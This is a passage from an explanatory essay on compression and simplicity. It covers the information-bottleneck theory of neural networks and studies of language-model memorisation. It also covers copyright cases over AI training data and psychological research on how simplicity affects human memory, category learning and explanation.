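| Nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

When β is 2, the best choice is to keep whether the number is odd or even and discard the rest. When β is 0.5, a bit of information about the target counts for only half as much as a bit kept, so the best choice is to keep nothing. Even if β were a million, it would be best to keep only whether the number is odd or even, because the other two bits contain no information about the target.

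If the target were instead whether the number is above 4, the second and third rows would swap places. A representation can be an ideal compression for one target and useless for another, so anyone who claims that a network compresses its input well has to specify the target.

### Do networks fit first and compress later?

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the bottleneck to neural networks in 2015. As Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning is Forgetting*, Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted that training would have two phases. In the fitting phase, a network's layers gain information about the correct labels. In the compression phase, they lose information about the input that isn't needed to predict the labels. According to the theory, the compression phase makes networks generalise.

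In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported seeing both phases in small networks. They plotted I(X;Z) against I(Z;Y) for each layer during training, and found that the layers first gained information about the label and then gradually lost information about the input.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the second phase depended on the kind of network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had mainly used networks that apply tanh, a non-linear function that flattens out near −1 and 1, after each weighted sum. Saxe and colleagues found the compression phase with functions that flatten out at both ends, but generally not with the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

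How researchers estimated the information helps explain this. A unit's output is a number with many decimal places, so two different inputs almost always produce slightly different outputs, and strictly speaking the network loses no information. To get a useful estimate, researchers sort the outputs into bins and treat all those in a bin as the same.

Suppose a unit's weighted sums for two inputs are 0.2 and 0.6. With tanh, the outputs are 0.20 and 0.54, which fall into different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the sums become 2 and 6, and the outputs become 0.96 and 0.99999. Both outputs now fall into the top bin, so the estimated information drops. With ReLU, the same change moves the outputs further apart, from 0.2 and 0.6 to 2 and 6.

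Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised well without a compression phase, and that others compressed but generalised poorly. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks did discard information about that part, but while fitting the labels rather than in a separate phase afterwards. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded in 2019 that generalisation does not necessarily require compression. The two-phase account therefore describes some networks under some methods of measurement, but does not explain generalisation as a whole.

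### *Learning is Forgetting*

In April 2026, Conklin and colleagues revived the idea and applied it to language models, which the earlier studies had not examined. They mainly used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved at many points during training.

The measurement uses 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. As a language model processes a passage, each layer produces an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Conklin and colleagues scaled all the embeddings to the same length, so that only their directions differed, and compared each one with 100 randomly chosen directions. They then calculated how widely the embeddings were spread over these directions.

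If the embeddings of a particular token are much less spread out than embeddings in general, an embedding's direction carries a lot of information about which token the model is reading. Comparing the two spreads gives an estimate of I(X;Z). Grouping the embeddings by the next token instead gives an estimate of I(Z;Y). Conklin and colleagues repeated the calculation for groups of two, three and four tokens.

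In the 7-billion-weight model, information about the next token rose first. Around the time the loss levelled off, information about the input began to fall, as the two-phase theory predicts. The 32-billion-weight model showed the same pattern. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase but never compressed much. Pythia 6.9B, an older model trained on far less text, was still gaining information about its input late in training.

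They summarise each model by a ratio that they call optimality:

optimality = I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

A ratio of 1 means that every bit the model keeps about the input helps predict what comes next. In the example with numbers from 1 to 8, keeping "odd or even" scores 1 and keeping the whole number scores 1/3. The ratio does not measure how much useful information remains, since a model that kept a single useful bit and discarded everything else would also score 1. Treating 1 as the limit is a simplification. Conklin and colleagues note that for some data the true bottleneck limit is lower, so even the best representation must keep some bits that do not help with prediction.

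They also compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks.

| Property of the embeddings | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about what comes next | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which response people prefer | 0.76 |

The correlation in the last row is the strongest in the table. It comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which human raters preferred, and has little to do with compressing web text. Preference information predicted to some extent how well models followed precise instructions (0.39), while optimality did not (0.07).

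A correlation of 0.52 is much weaker than the 0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between benchmark scores and bits per character, though they used different models and tests. The comparison also cannot show that compression caused the better scores.

The objection about bins applies less strongly here. OLMo 2's embeddings do not pass through tanh, so the mechanism that Saxe and colleagues identified does not operate. But 100 directions are a coarse grid for embeddings with thousands of numbers. A fall in the estimate shows that embeddings have bunched together, though later layers may still be able to tell them apart. Conklin and colleagues say that their figure allows comparisons between models on the same data but does not estimate the true entropy.

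For groups of three and four tokens, the model lost information about the following text as well as about the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. Even if this is right, the model was discarding some of the information the bottleneck is supposed to preserve.

Conklin and colleagues distinguish their subject from the kind of lossless coding that Delétang and colleagues tested, which recovers the text exactly. *Learning is Forgetting* measures which distinctions survive inside the model as it processes a passage, and the process produces no file from which to decode that passage. Its results also do not concern the size of the weights or the training text. X is the passage the model is currently processing, so a low I(X;Z) does not show that the model has lost information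 about the text it trained on.

### The blurry JPEG

The idea that a language model is a lossy copy of its training text reached a wide audience in February 2023, when the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published the essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* in *The New Yorker*. Chiang began with a German construction company that copied a floor plan on a Xerox photocopier. The three rooms on the plan had different areas, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13 square metres. The labels looked similar, so the machine had stored only one of them to save memory and used it for all three rooms.

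Chiang suggested that ChatGPT's false statements were errors of the same kind, plausible reconstructions of details that the compression had discarded. He added that people credit the program with understanding because it rephrases its sources, and that they would be less impressed if it quoted web pages word for word.

Cho, replying in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, agreed that JPEG and language models are both lossy compression, but said they compress probability distributions. JPEG maps many slightly different photographs to the same file, and training maps the distribution of human text to a simpler one. Cho warned that this view is of little help in working out how many bits it takes to describe one particular picture or text. That limitation matters a great deal when the argument moves from chatbot quality to copyright, where the question is usually about one particular book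 or song.

Authors made this argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit in a California federal court over the use of their books to train Claude. *The Fallacy of Compression*, by the legal scholar Matthew Sag, quotes the transcript of a hearing on 22 May 2025, which summarises the view of the plaintiffs' expert. On this view, training compresses the books' expressive content into the model, as lossy compression does with a file, so the use could not be "transformative". Under American law, a transformative use is more likely to be fair use, which needs no permission. Like the summary of Karpathy's talk, the transcript wrongly gives a ZIP file as an example of lossy compression.

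Sag replies that "compression" is accurate as computer scientists use the word but misleads nearly everyone else. People treat an MP3 as equivalent to the original recording. The format also discards the same kinds of detail from every song by fixed rules, so what survives is predictable. Language models, however, retain some texts almost word for word and nothing recognisable of others. Repetition in the training data makes retention more likely, but beyond such generalities nobody can predict which works a model can reproduce.

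Sag is right that the label proves nothing about any given book. Finding a novel in the training data shows that a model has learned from it, but showing that the novel is in some sense still in the model requires extracting it or measuring what remains. The same reasoning limits Sag's side of the dispute, because a model that has discarded nearly all of its training text may still have kept this novel.

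### How much text do models retain?

*The Files are in the Computer* (A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation in a way suited to the legal question. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. The paper uses "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and "regurgitation" for cases where the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. Under this definition, a model can learn from a text without memorising it.

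Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues instead count bits, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They point out that getting a model to produce a text is not always evidence of memorisation. A model asked to repeat "cat" a thousand times will do so whether or not that text was in its training data, and one that gives the right value for 2^100 may have calculated it. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

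memorised bits = (bits to encode the text with the reference model) − (bits to encode it with both models available)

Suppose a stanza takes 300 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 with the model being tested. The tested model has then memorised 260 bits of it. If the stanza took 310 bits with the tested model, the coder would use the reference model instead, and the measured memorisation would be zero.

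Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences have no pattern to learn, and each takes 704 bits to store, or 11 per token. The number of memorised bits rose with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorising.

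The figure varies between models. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of small models.

Even so, these figures allow a rough calculation for Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, an average of 0.002 bits per token of training text. If a good reference model can compress ordinary text to about 2.9 bits per token, Llama 3 could store about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of its training text. It therefore cannot be a copy of all that text, even a blurry one. But 10 billion tokens are also more than 70,000 novels of 100,000 words each, and even at 0.8 bits per weight there would be room for about 16,000. Real models use much of their capacity for general patterns, and nobody has checked the calculation at this size,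 but an average over the whole training set cannot show whether the model stored a particular book.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with duplicates carefully removed. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it produced the rest. Models with very small training sets could complete every passage they had trained on. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. At that point, completing a passage was evidence of general skill at predicting text rather than evidence that the model had stored the passage.

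A model's weights can also retain some information about a text, but too little to reconstruct it. Morris and colleagues tested whether a low loss on a passage indicates that the passage was in the training data. In some cases, this test was highly accurate (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing) even though the models could not complete any of the passages. They predict that the test will do no better than guessing on a typical passage for models trained on as much text as current ones.

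Passages from famous books are atypical because many copies and quotations of them circulate online. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest near-verbatim blocks of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that four commercial models produced: 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. From *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer novel, Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words in total, or 1.3% of the book.

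General skill at writing English cannot explain blocks of several thousand words. These blocks are direct evidence that passages can be recovered, and the results on deduplicated web text do not contradict this. At 2.9 bits per token, the 9,070-word block would take up only about 4 kilobytes.

The same models often added text of their own that reused the book's plot, themes and character names. Someone who had read the book once could also write such text, so whether it infringes copyright is a separate question.

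### What the courts have decided

Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. (Lemley used to represent Anthropic and other defendants in several of these lawsuits.) Few of the decisions so far have depended on whether a model contains a copy.

| Case | Claim | Outcome |
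|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (US, 2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, 2025) | The model is a derivative work because it trained on protected works | Dismissed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, June 2025) | Copying books to train a model infringes copyright | Training was fair use |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK, November 2025) | The weights of an image model are an infringing copy | Rejected, appeal allowed |
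| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | The models contain the lyrics of particular songs | Upheld, under appeal |
| *GEMA v. Suno* (Munich, July 2026) | The models contain particular pieces of music | Largely upheld |

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that in *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use, but that his ruling did not extend to Anthropic's library of pirated books. The comparison with compression thus did not persuade the court that training could not be transformative. But the ruling was about the copies Anthropic made to train the model. Lemley and Cooper write that no American court has yet had to decide whether a model itself contains a copy of a work.

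The first Munich case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT produced for users. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, persuaded the Munich Regional Court that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in OpenAI's models (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). The court's definition of memorisation, quoted in CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), distinguishes between extracting information from the training data and taking over the data completely. German law permits copying for text and data mining, the analysis of texts for patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to memorisation in the model.

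The second Munich case involved Suno, a program that generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six well-known songs, with the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but gave no melody, harmony or rhythm. Because the prompt contained the lyrics, only the music could count as evidence. According to the judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), they entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for the others, and GEMA picked the clearest results for the trial. This selection makes it hard to tell how often an ordinary user would get the tune, though GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing music. It casts less doubt on the claim that the tune was in the model, because a program is unlikely to produce a long, distinctive melody by chance in 176 attempts.

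Suno's training converted the recordings into tokens covering 10 to 50 milliseconds each, deliberately dropping detail. The court nevertheless found that the models reproduced the songs. It compared them to JPEG and MP3 files, as The Freelance reports in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison is sounder here than in the *Bartz* hearing because the court applied it to six pieces of music that the program had reproduced, rather than to the training data as a whole.

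The Freelance calls the decision a direct contradiction of the British ruling in Getty's case. As Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* explains, the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not reproduce Getty's photographs and so were not an infringing copy. But the claimants made different arguments. GEMA argued that the model contained particular songs. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues on appeal that something can be an "infringing copy" in British law even if it never contained an actual copy. A court could consistently accept GEMA's claim and reject Getty's if it had evidence that works could be recovered from the model in GEMA's case but not in Getty's. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* covers Getty's case before the Court of Appeal.

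There is still disagreement about models that contain a work but do not output it. Suno told the Munich court that it had introduced measures to prevent infringement. GEMA answered that these measures only blocked certain outputs and left the memorised music in the model. The court's order forbids Suno both to store the songs "in model form" in Germany and to produce altered versions of them, so filtering the outputs would not be enough to comply. By contrast, Sag thinks that under American law, memorisation matters to fair use only if it shows up in what users of the finished product receive.

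Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely reading of current law. Under this test, the same weights could be a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of most other novels in the training data.

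## Simplicity in human memory, learning and explanation

Psychologists have applied the mathematics of code length to people as well as to machines. Writers often conflate three findings when they say that people like simplicity: people remember simple material better, learn simple categories more easily, and judge simple explanations to be better. None of these findings implies the others; a rhyme, for example, is easy to remember whether or not it explains anything. The experimenters also measured simplicity differently, by counting bits, mentions of features in a formula, or causes.

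### Memory for patterned material

The letters FBICIA are easier to remember than HSGABJ for anyone who knows the FBI and the CIA, because the six letters can be grouped into two familiar names. Psychologists call this grouping of associated items chunking. It looks like compression, and Brady, Konkle and Alvarez tested whether it follows the mathematics of codes in *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (2009).

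Their first experiment used displays of four objects, each with one coloured circle inside another, and eight different colours in every display. Participants saw each display for a second and, a second after it disappeared, had to say which colour had been at one marked place. For half of the 20 participants, the computer paired the colours at random. For the others, four pairs, such as red inside blue, made up about 80% of the pairs they saw.

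Brady and colleagues turned the share of correct answers, PC, into the number of colours a person must have remembered, K, after allowing for lucky guesses:

K = (64 × PC − 8)/7

Someone who remembers nothing gets one answer in eight right by guessing, so K is 0. Someone who gets half right has remembered about 3.4 colours. Participants who saw random pairs remembered 2.7 colours on average. Those who saw the favourite pairs remembered 5.4 by the ninth block, but only 3.0 in the tenth, when the pairs became random.

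Code lengths can explain the difference. There are 56 ways to put one of the eight colours inside another, so a random pair takes log2 56, or 5.8 bits. In the patterned displays, each favourite pair had a probability of about 0.215 and takes 2.2 bits, while every other pair takes 8.5. The average is about 3.1 bits if each pair is treated as a separate draw. Brady and colleagues made a similar calculation for each stage of the experiment, using the probabilities that a learner could have estimated from the pairs seen so far. People remembered more colours when the code was shorter (a correlation of −0.96). The number of colours remembered multiplied by the bits per colour stayed at roughly 10 throughout. A different assumption about how people encode a single colour would change the figure of 10, but the product would still be roughly constant.

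Participants don't seem to have simply remembered one colour of each pair and guessed its usual partner. If they had, they would often have named that partner when they got an unusual pair wrong. They did so 9% of the time, less than the 14% expected by chance.

Ngiam, Brissenden and Awh repeated the experiment in *“Memory compression” effects in visual working memory are contingent on explicit long-term memory* (2019) and found the same improvement. At the end, they tested whether participants could say which colours went together, and only those who knew every pair had benefited. Brady and colleagues had reported that people who noticed no pattern benefited just as much, but only three participants were in that group. Ngiam and colleagues conclude that a participant who recognised a familiar pair stored a single item for it and later retrieved the rest from long-term memory. They cite another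 experiment in which the benefit appeared only when people had more than a second to answer.

On both accounts, people use a short code for familiar pairs. The accounts differ on whether working memory, the small store for things a person is holding in mind, ever contains more than three or four items. Evidence from Ngiam and colleagues suggests that it does not. In that case the 10-bit limit doesn't count the decoder, which is the table of pairs, because the table is stored in long-term memory, where space is plentiful. People similarly leave out the weights when they use a language model to compress a single article.

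Frequent pairs are only one kind of regularity. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Mathy and Feldman found that people recalled lists of digits better when the lists contained rising or falling runs, but did not suggest how the compression might work. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) proposed a description language for sequences of two tones, A and B. Its instructions are to stay on the same tone, to switch to the other, and to repeat any instruction or group of instructions a given number of times. Repetition adds little length, so the description of AAABBBAAABBB is no longer than that of AAABBB. Both use two instructions and two numbers.

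Participants heard a sequence repeatedly and had to press a key when one of its tones was wrong. This tested their memory of the sequence without asking them to recall it. Across ten sequences of 16 tones, the length of a sequence's shortest description correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of its complexity and at 0.98 with a score combining their speed and errors. At the highest level of complexity, participants noticed only 41% of the wrong tones.

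People can also detect a wrong tone because it makes an unusual transition, such as two Bs in a row in a sequence that has none. After allowing for this, Planton and colleagues found that each extra unit of description length worsened the combined score by 52 milliseconds for sequences of 16 tones, 24 for 12 tones and 11 for 8. For 6 tones the effect was about 1 millisecond and could have been chance. People can hold six tones in mind without compressing them. These results suggest that people compress a sequence when it would not otherwise fit in memory.

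The new measure predicted performance better than six others, including the Lempel–Ziv complexity that Mingard and colleagues used for neural networks. But people found one sequence, ABBAABABBAAB, much harder than its short description implied. The language describes the first half as AB, BA, AB, which splits up the repeated tones, whereas people seem to hear A, BB, AA, B. When Planton and colleagues banned descriptions that split repeated tones, the measure's value for ABBAAB rose from 5 to 9, and the measure fitted the data even better. They made this change after seeing the results and tested it on much the same data, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The improvement also implies that people were not using the shortest description in the original language.

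### Categories and the length of a rule

A person who learns a category can forget the examples and keep the rule. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic experiments on how hard different rules are to learn, using categories defined by three yes-or-no features.

A set of eight shapes covers every combination of black or white, triangle or circle, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight as members of a category, but many have the same structure. For instance, "the black ones" and "the large ones" both depend on a single feature. If one ignores which feature plays which part, only six types remain. Both of these examples are type I. Type II depends on two features, as in "black triangles and white circles" of any size. In type VI all three features matter, so a shape might belong if it has exactly two of the properties black, triangular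 and large, or none of them. People learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Psychologists have since replicated this order many times.

Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that the difficulty of learning a category is proportional to the length of the shortest formula that defines it. The formula can use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times features appear in it. A formula that lists the four members of any of the six types has a length of 12, because each member has three features.

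For type I, the list contains large black triangles, small black triangles, large black circles and small black circles. It includes both sizes of each shape, so it shortens to "black and triangular, or black and circular", and then to "black", with a length of 1. For type II, size drops out in the same way, leaving "black and triangular, or white and circular". This can't be shortened further, so the length is 4. For type VI, no feature drops out. The list can only be shortened by sharing a word between members, which gives "black and (triangular and small, or circular and large), or white and (triangular and large, or circular and small)", with a length of 10.

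Feldman tested 41 types of category with drawings of amoebas that differed in features such as the number and shading of their nuclei. Participants studied all the examples and non-examples of a species on one screen, then sorted the amoebas one at a time. They made more mistakes when the category's formula was longer. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples", although swapping the labels doesn't change the length of the formula. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.50). In their 2013 review, *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percentage points of this to the labels, which leaves about 30 for the length of the formula.

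The effect of the labels helped Feldman explain the old puzzle of why people learn "black and triangular" more easily than "black or triangular", though the formulas are equally long. Two features give four combinations, and both rules separate one combination from the other three. Under the "and" rule, the single combination is the positive example, while under the "or" rule, the other three are.

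The match with Shepard's order depended on mistakes in the formulas. Finding the shortest formula is computationally very hard in general, so Feldman had used approximate methods. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) found shorter formulas for some of Shepard's types and showed that the corrected lengths no longer predict the right order. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) counts 9 of the 41 published lengths as too long.

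The result also depends on which logical operators the formulas can use. Feldman's formulas could not use "or else", meaning one or the other but not both. The last column of the table shows the shortest lengths when "or else" is allowed.

| Type | How hard people find it | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Length if "or else" is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Second easiest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
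| III | Middle | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | Middle | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | Middle | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the corrected formulas, type III is as short as type II, although people find it harder. Adding "or else" to the vocabulary lets the formula for type VI, the hardest category, mention each of the three features only once. This makes it shorter than the formulas for types III and IV, and moves it from longest to joint third shortest. A change of vocabulary can also make a formula longer, as the earlier example of the Sheffer stroke showed.

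A defender of the theory can reply that the vocabulary is a claim about the mind, and that the difficulty of type VI is evidence that people have no short mental equivalent of "or else". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) take this approach in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They show that different sets of basic operations predict different learning curves, so researchers can compare vocabularies with the data instead of assuming one. This is sensible, but it makes the theory easier to fit. If researchers choose a vocabulary because it matches the known order of difficulty, the match is no longer evidence that people minimise length. They need to test the vocabulary on categories they didn't use to choose it.

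In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman asked the same question about features that vary continuously. They had 14 people play a video game in which they had to tell enemy spaceships from friendly ones by the size of two parts. The possible ships formed a square, divided into a 4-by-4 grid, and either the enemies or the friends occupied four of the cells. Fass and Feldman described each of the 12 arrangements in a language of rectangles and used minimum description length to find the shortest description, counting both the rectangles and the corrections needed to pick out the right cells. The lengths ranged from about 8 to 28 bits and explained 38% of the variation in performance. A language of diagonal lines would have ranked the arrangements differently. Fass and Feldman acknowledge that the choice of language matters and say the "cognitive code" people actually use is still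 to be discovered.

People's written descriptions of categories are another source of evidence. In an experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, people worked out how three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible formulas. Many used words outside the vocabulary of "and", "or" and "not", such as "the same position". One participant wrote that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". That rule takes six mentions of switches in Feldman's vocabulary, and every theory in the review predicts that it should be hard. But it was easy for people who thought of it in those words.

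Other theories explain the difficulty of Feldman's categories about as well without relying on the shortest formula. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that people picture the separate cases that make up a category and drop any feature that makes no difference. That leaves one case for type I, two for type II and four for type VI. The number of cases explains 57% of the variation in difficulty. Vigo measures whether the members of a category stay in it when one of their features changes. A black object in type I stays in the category if its size or shape changes, whereas any single change removes an object from type VI. This measure, combined with the size of the category, explains about 42% of the variation. In Vigo's view, people find irregular categories hard because looking for regularities overloads working memory.

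All these measures improve when a category has redundant features, so their level of agreement is unsurprising. The experiments are strong evidence that people learn regular categories more easily, but much weaker evidence that the length of the shortest formula is the reason.

### One cause or two

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose a sick alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could each cause one. Other things being equal, people preferred the explanation with a single disease.

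Preferring a single disease may be reasonable when people don't know how common the diseases are, because having two diseases at once is usually less likely than having one. Lombrozo also told people how common the diseases were. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 100, while the other two each affect 1 in 5 and occur independently. Then 1 alien in 25 has both, so the two-disease explanation is four times as likely, and anyone who cared only about probability would choose it. Lombrozo found that most people gave up the simpler explanation only when the odds against it were on the order of ten to one. Those who stuck with an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

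Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, but this measure doesn't specify which causes people count. Suppose a patient has pneumonia and shingles. One doctor says the two infections arose independently, and another says an immune disorder led to both. The second explanation mentions three conditions instead of two, but only the immune disorder is left unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Michael Pacer and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, or root causes, rather than fewer causes in total.

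An explanation can therefore be longer to state and still seem simpler. Code lengths based on probability can produce the same preference for a single root cause. If the immune disorder has a probability of 1 in 1,000, encoding it takes about 10 bits. If it leads to each infection half the time, each infection adds 1 bit, for a total of about 12. Two independent infections, each with a probability of 1 in 100, take 13.3 bits, so the explanation with one root cause has the shorter code. But if the disorder led to each infection only one time in ten, the total would be 16.6 bits, and the independent infections would have the shorter code. Pacer and Lombrozo did find a stronger preference for a single root cause when it was strongly linked to its effects.

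Probability cannot fully explain the results, because people gave some weight to the number of root causes even when the evidence favoured the more complex explanation. Committing to a simpler but less likely explanation also distorted people's memory of the cases they had seen.

Other studies have found a preference for complexity. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Jeffrey Zemla, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people to rate explanations written by others online, many from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching* (2020), Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer report that people expect complex events to have complex explanations.

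These results do not necessarily conflict with Lombrozo's. In her experiment both explanations accounted for the symptoms, whereas a single cause usually does not explain every feature of an event such as a war or a bankruptcy. Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. They found that people preferred simplicity more strongly when thinking about physical systems than about social ones.

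Minimum description length makes a similar trade-off. An extra cause lengthens the hypothesis but may shorten the description of the facts by more, so preferring a complex explanation can still be consistent with preferring the shortest total description. But unless researchers can calculate both lengths before seeing which explanation people choose, any choice would confirm the theory. None of these studies of explanation calculated the total description length.

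### A single principle

In *Simplicity: a unifying principle in cognitive science?* (2003), Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proposed that a preference for short descriptions underlies much of perception, learning and reasoning. They credit the basic idea to the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. They suggest that when several patterns fit what a person has observed, the mind favours the one that gives the observations the shortest code, with Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal measure of length.

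Many of their examples come from vision. People see a drawing of a straight line as a straight line, although it could also show an irregular curve that happens to look straight from one angle. The curve would take longer to describe. Similarly, a drawing of a small ellipse could show a much larger ellipse tilted sharply away from the viewer. The two shapes seem equally simple, but the tilted one would no longer match the drawing if its angle changed slightly, so its description has to state the angle more precisely, which takes extra bits.

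They also cite Feldman's result on categories, and evidence that people judge a stimulus to be less random, and process and remember it more easily, when they can find more structure in it. They extend the idea to scientific reasoning and to similarity, treating two things as similar if a short set of instructions can turn one into the other.

Chater and Vitányi propose that people prefer short descriptions and that they should. They support the second claim with theorems about probable hypotheses and successful prediction. Sterkenburg's analysis of Solomonoff's predictor showed that those theorems do not establish that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. One could still accept either claim without the other, since people might have the preference whether or not it is justified.

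Chater and Vitányi point out two obstacles to testing whether people prefer simple patterns. Exact predictions depend on how the mind represents things, which is disputed. The mind might also choose the simplest pattern it can find but miss a simpler one. They describe the evidence as consistent with their simplicity principle, which they call "worth pursuing".

Jean-Louis Dessalles's simplicity theory makes the dependence on a particular mind part of the definition. It is chiefly a theory of what people find surprising or interesting. It compares two quantities:

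unexpectedness = complexity of producing an event − complexity of describing it

A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so producing any particular one takes about 24 bits. Describing a typical result also takes about 24 bits, and nobody finds it surprising. But an observer can describe the result 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as "the first six", which might take only 4 bits. The difference between producing and describing this result is then 20 bits, so it feels like a one-in-a-million event, although it is exactly as likely as any other.

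*Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data* (Dessalles and Sileno, 2024) argues that the lack of a universal description language is an advantage in psychology. The digits 7, 1, 9, 1, 2, 0, 2, 8 look complex to most people, but they are simple for someone who has them as a telephone number, because that person needs only a pointer to something already in memory. A theory of human simplicity should allow for such differences.

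Dessalles and Sileno tested the idea on passwords. Their program described passwords using six operations, such as repeating a character or counting upwards. It gave 123456, the most popular password in their list, a complexity of only 10.4 bits. But it gave "qwerty", the third most popular, 36.5 bits, and "iloveyou", the eighth, 42.5. The program had no dictionary containing the words in "iloveyou", and it ordered letters alphabetically, not by their position on a keyboard, as in "qwerty". Among the popular passwords, the relation between simplicity and use was hardly visible, though Dessalles and Sileno say that it would have been obvious if they had included long random passwords.

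Dessalles and Sileno then tried to explain why some numbers appear more often than others on the web. When the program treated numbers as strings of digits, it made 1111 and 1234 simpler than 1000, although people write 1000 more often. A second version, based on the idea that people use round numbers as reference points for quantities, made 500, 1000 and 1500 much too simple. They conclude that people probably use both the digits and the quantity, depending on context.

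Both failures are understandable, and in each case one can see what to add to the description language. But adding the right item can explain almost any popular password or number after the fact. The operations in the program were also chosen by hand. Allowing each person a different language makes the theory more realistic, but researchers then have more work to do to find out what that language contains before they make a prediction.

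### Limited memory and beliefs about probability

Even if a measure of description length predicts what people do, they may not be trying to minimise it. People could be compressing long sequences of tones because their working memory is small, and they would not need to if they could write the tones down. Limited memory could also explain why people struggle with type VI, since they have to keep track of four separate cases.

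Limited memory is a less convincing explanation of why people prefer a diagnosis of one disease to a diagnosis of two, because both are short enough to hold in mind. People's beliefs about probability are a more likely cause. Someone who has learned that serious diseases rarely occur together will start out favouring a single disease, even without a general preference for short descriptions.

The two kinds of explanation can be hard to tell apart because code length and probability are closely related. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe category learning as Bayesian inference over logical rules that a grammar can generate. If code lengths match the probabilities the grammar gives to the rules, a learner who favours probable rules will make the same decisions as one who favours rules with short codes. Chater and Vitányi say that the Bayesian approach to vision is mathematically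 close to theirs.

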